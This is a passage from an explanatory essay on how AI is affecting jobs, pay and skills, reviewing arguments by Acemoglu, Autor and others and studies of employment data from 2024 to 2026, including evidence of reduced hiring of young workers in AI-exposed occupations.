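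His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Better electronic records helped, but the occupation exists mainly because, from the 1960s, nurses and doctors set up training and certification and fought the American Medical Association to change the rules. Using AI to spread expertise in the same way would probably involve similar fights.

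In this account, workers still need training even when they have AI. An online video about replacing a fuse box is useful to an electrician but dangerous to a novice. Experts can also use AI badly. Autor describes an experiment in which AI predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet access to them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists often overruled predictions made with high confidence and deferred to those made with low confidence.

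Acemoglu and colleagues, including Autor, point out that spreading expertise also hurts some workers. Ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to almost anyone with a car, a licence and a smartphone. Between 2000 and 2018, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for all workers. Many of the newcomers were presumably better off than in their previous jobs, while established drivers faced more competition. If AI let nurses do more of what doctors do, the same could happen higher up the pay scale, which might well reduce inequality.

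AI's progress is a bigger problem for Autor's case. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine must be almost flawless to replace an expert but can make mistakes and still be a useful adviser. That is a good argument for collaboration while AI is unreliable, but it weakens as AI improves. A system good enough to guide a nurse through a difficult diagnosis may soon be good enough to make the diagnosis itself. The nurse would still provide physical care and perhaps have legal responsibility for the patient, but her judgement would be worth less.

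Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration in AI around the turn of 2026 had surprised him. He now thinks AI will definitely be able to do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be "huge". The 10 per cent figure is about twice the share of tasks in his 2024 forecast, but that forecast counted only work that firms could profitably automate.

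### Can governments steer AI?

The economist Joshua Gans finds a contradiction in the idea of pro-worker AI. A tool that gives expertise to more people makes that expertise less scarce and so less valuable. Universal schooling made literacy less scarce in the same way, and nobody calls schooling bad for workers. Gans also argues that a tool's effects are hard to predict, and that economists should identify a market failure before they propose remedies.

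The rents argument does identify one, so the criticism seems too harsh on that point. It is fairer about the remedies, because several of them, such as building AI expertise in government, have no obvious connection to rents. Prediction is also difficult. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two tools. One is an AI assistant that guides cleaners at a social enterprise employing people with disabilities, and the other is the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little between the two, and they can't say which approach will win out.

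Cowen raised the problem in July 2026, asking Acemoglu whether a regulator would have to inspect how every company uses AI. Acemoglu said he had never wanted that. He would start by changing the aspirations of tech entrepreneurs, with public policy in a "supporting role". He had similarly told Keynes that public debate could change the industry. This approach avoids the need for an all-knowing regulator, but it is a weaker remedy. If firms automate because it is profitable, better aspirations won't be enough unless something also changes what is profitable. Acemoglu also told Cowen he would revise his productivity estimate "up a little bit, but not radically".

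Acemoglu had just signed a statement that makes a much more general case for steering AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed when it was released in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that the risks include large-scale job displacement. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people, but names no specific policies.

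The statement's vagueness helped it attract people who disagree. Axios (2026) reports that Cowen signed, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic did too. Mordecai Kurz of Stanford also signed but told Guggenheim that the statement was too weak because it gives governments no principle to follow. His own principle is that companies should design AI to augment workers instead of replacing them.

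John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the idea of steering technology. In a post quoted by Axios, he was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. The steam engine is an awkward example because it dates from the same period as the ruined weavers. Cochrane can point out that riches eventually followed, but Acemoglu can reply that workers waited decades for them.

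Cunningham describes the present as "driving in the fog", and that uncertainty can be used to argue either for acting now or for waiting. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argues that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so those who wait for certainty will act too late. Cochrane worries that policymakers who act now will have no idea what they are doing.

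## Evidence on employment, wages and skills, 2024 to 2026

Keynes has published little on AI and jobs since the Acemoglu interview, partly because she was on maternity leave. Martin Wolf stood in for her on the podcast during that time, as the Financial Times told listeners in late 2024.

In March 2026 Keynes asked Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor where AI was showing up in the productivity data. The Financial Times listed an article by Erik Brynjolfsson as further reading. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson, who points out that a new official revision had lowered US payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs while output stayed strong. He estimates that productivity rose by 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its earlier average of 1.4 per cent. But 403,000 jobs is about a quarter of 1 per cent of US payrolls, so the revision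 explains little of the acceleration. Lower immigration could also have slowed job growth.

The May 2026 interview with Austan Goolsbee was about inflation. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Goolsbee argued the same week that the Federal Reserve's response to a productivity boom should depend on whether people expect it. If they do, they may spend the gains in advance, and the Fed may need higher interest rates to contain inflation. Higher rates discourage hiring, so AI could reduce employment this way even without replacing any workers.

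In June Keynes interviewed Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, mainly about how countries without a leading AI company can secure access to the technology. The notes in the Financial Times' *The Economics Show with Soumaya Keynes* also include the question of whether AI will boost economies or break them. The show covered jobs most directly in a November 2025 episode on whether AI is to blame for a frozen labour market, but the Financial Times credits that conversation to Wolf and Krugman.

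Keynes's 2024 work left open whether AI is reducing employment and whose pay it raises or lowers. The main studies of AI and employment provide the best evidence on both questions, though none of the notes to her episodes mentions them.

### Little change overall

Some of the most careful evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, published in 2025. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers.

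Workers who choose to use chatbots may differ from those who don't, so Humlum and Vestergaard also compared people whose employers encouraged chatbot use with people whose employers didn't. Encouragement raised use from 47 to 83 per cent. They then compared how the two groups' earnings and hours had changed since ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent.

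This is less surprising given that users reported saving an average of only about 3 per cent of their hours, far less than in the early experiments. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that at most 7 per cent of the gain reached workers' pay. That would raise earnings by about 0.2 per cent, too little for the study to detect. About 8 per cent of workers had new tasks because of AI, including teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

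The best-known American study with a similar conclusion is by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution. The FT covered it on 1 October 2025 under the headline "AI is not killing jobs, US study finds". Acemoglu commented on AI hype for the article, according to an MIT notice with the same title (2025). Gimbel had appeared on The Economics Show less than two weeks earlier, but to talk about tariffs.

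Gimbel and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. Their index is

D = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ(now) − *s*ᵢ(then)|,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of workers in occupation *i*. In an economy with only two occupations, if clerks fall from 10 to 8 per cent of workers and carers rise from 90 to 92 per cent, the index is 2 per cent. That is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

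By this measure, the American job mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the acceleration began before ChatGPT was released. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had also held steady. Large-scale replacement of office workers would have shown up in these figures.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a less reassuring study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. They then compared changes in employment across these groups within the same firm, so that a bad year for the firm would affect all the groups being compared.

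By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. An update that November put the decline at 16 per cent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak.

A relative decline is easy to misread as an absolute one. If a firm starts with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed jobs, and ends with 96 and 110, employment in the exposed jobs has fallen by 13 per cent relative to the others, but only four of those jobs have gone. IBTimes UK's *AI Jobs at Risk* (2026) reports a 13 per cent fall in young workers' employment in highly exposed fields since ChatGPT's launch. The figure matches the one in the 2025 paper, and many readers will probably take it to mean that 13 in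 every 100 such jobs have disappeared.

Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it to augment work. AI would explain this pattern better than a general slump in hiring would.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found a similar pattern in résumé and job-posting data covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its operations. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The relative fall came mostly from slower hiring of juniors, and departures did not increase. Firms that advertise such jobs may differ from others in many ways, but the result suggests how the number of entry-level jobs can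 shrink without mass layoffs.

### How both results can be true

Entrants to exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they can do badly without much effect on national figures. If they made up 2 per cent of American workers and 13 per cent of them moved to other occupations, Gimbel's index would rise by only 0.26 percentage points.

A household survey includes very few young software developers. If a month's sample contained 60 developers aged 22 to 25, a 20 per cent fall would remove 12 people, and chance alone could easily produce a change of that size. Payroll records are much better for such small groups, but ADP's clients are not a random sample of American employers. The Danish surveys covered people who already had jobs, so they are weak evidence about graduates whom nobody hired.

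The amount of AI use also limits how large the overall effect could have been. By mid-2025, generative AI was involved in 5.7 per cent of work hours, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI cut a quarter of the time that this work would otherwise have taken, it saved just under two hours in every hundred, so total employment would have fallen by less than 2 per cent even if firms had turned the whole saving into job cuts. But if firms made all the cuts in one group of workers, they could do that group a lot of damage.

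### Did AI cause the decline?

The timing makes it hard to separate AI from other causes. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was almost free. Then the Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5 per cent in July 2023. Advertised software jobs were already falling when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A firm that wants to shrink without dismissing anyone stops recruiting, which mostly hurts young people.

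Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within firms, which removes shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally. They also found the decline when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so a bust in software can't be the whole explanation. But if a bank hired too many junior analysts in 2021 and then corrected its mistake, their method wouldn't remove the effect, because it would affect one kind of job more than another.

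Speakers on *Why Are Young People Giving Up on Work?*, a podcast from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think-tank, argue that higher employer National Insurance contributions, new employment rights and higher minimum wages for the young have made hiring more expensive in Britain. They also note that unemployment had fallen to 4.9 per cent mostly because people had left the workforce rather than found jobs. The minimum wage is unlikely to explain a fall in graduate recruitment at law firms, which pay far more, but it could matter a great deal in shops and restaurants, where exposure to generative AI is low. Figures for total youth employment include both kinds of employer.

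If over-hiring is the main cause, recruitment of juniors should recover once firms no longer have excess staff. If AI is the main cause, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs should widen as AI improves and start to appear among workers in their late twenties and thirties. The update from 13 to 16 per cent fits the second prediction better, but a few extra months of data aren't enough to establish the main cause.

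### Pay and the value of experience

So far, pay has changed less than hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found little difference in salary trends by age or exposure to AI, and the Danish study found no effect on earnings. Firms seldom cut the pay of existing staff, so they may first respond to AI by recruiting fewer people.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the online marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT's release and found that freelancers in the most affected kinds of work, such as copy-editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers with strong records did no better than the rest. The translator in the earlier example would probably see the effects sooner as a freelancer than as an employee, because freelancers have no salary to protect them.

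Average pay can be misleading when hiring changes. For example, a team of ten senior staff on £60,000 and five juniors on £30,000 would have average pay of £50,000. If the number of juniors fell to two, the average would rise by 10 per cent to £55,000, even though nobody got a raise.

The decline in junior hiring is compatible with the experiments in which AI helped novices most. Those experiments measured what people could do with AI once they had the job, but an employer also considers what a senior worker can do with it. If a lawyer can use AI to get in minutes the research that used to take a trainee a day, the lawyer no longer needs the trainee's help, even if AI has made the trainee faster too.

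Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from books and courses than knowledge picked up on the job. Recent graduates have mostly the first kind. This is a plausible explanation for the age pattern, though their payroll records don't directly measure what workers know. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, graduates of middling universities lost the most, while those from the most and least selective ones were less affected.

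If AI keeps replacing junior work, firms may run short of experienced staff. Each firm can save money by letting its competitors train the next generation, and the shortage would take years to appear.

### The argument in 2026

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). The finding is awkward for the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), an interview with the economist Jed Kolko from the same month, starts from a similar view of the data.

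The economist Alex Imas makes a related case in The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026). Most executives surveyed expect AI to create jobs or make little difference to hiring, and employment in software engineering is still growing. That growth is compatible with the fall in employment among young developers. If they are a tenth of the profession and their number falls by 20 per cent, the profession still grows as long as the number of older developers rises by more than about 2.2 per cent.

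Others think the harm has begun. "Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to," Simon Johnson told the FT in June (MIT, *Simon Johnson*, 2026). *Graduates Face AI Job Crisis* (Puri, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund warned in October that AI could reduce openings for graduates. The Fund estimates that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, a much broader category than jobs it could eliminate.

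McCrory's conclusion is well supported for the labour market as a whole, but it doesn't rule out harm to new entrants, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant still counts as employed. The payroll evidence is strong enough to justify taking that harm seriously, but it doesn't show how much of it AI has caused.

The detailed studies also cover an earlier period of AI, with the Danish surveys ending in 2024 and the first payroll results in July 2025. According to Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that can do legal work, in early February 2026, and shares in the legal-information company Thomson Reuters fell 16 per cent in a day. That month Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told the FT that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to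 18 months. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong, but employment would have to change extremely fast for it to come true.

### What people expect

Public opinion has changed faster than the employment figures. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Klein cites a March 2026 poll in which 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Only 30 per cent were worried about their own jobs.

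Women may have more reason to worry than men. In rich countries, nearly one in ten employed women works in the occupations most exposed to automation by AI, compared with 3.5 per cent of men, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (2026). These figures don't measure job losses.

Expectations about AI can affect employment even if they turn out to be wrong. If enough students decide against becoming translators because they expect AI to take over the work, the number of young translators will fall without any agency cutting jobs. Researchers could easily mistake that fall for AI replacing translators.
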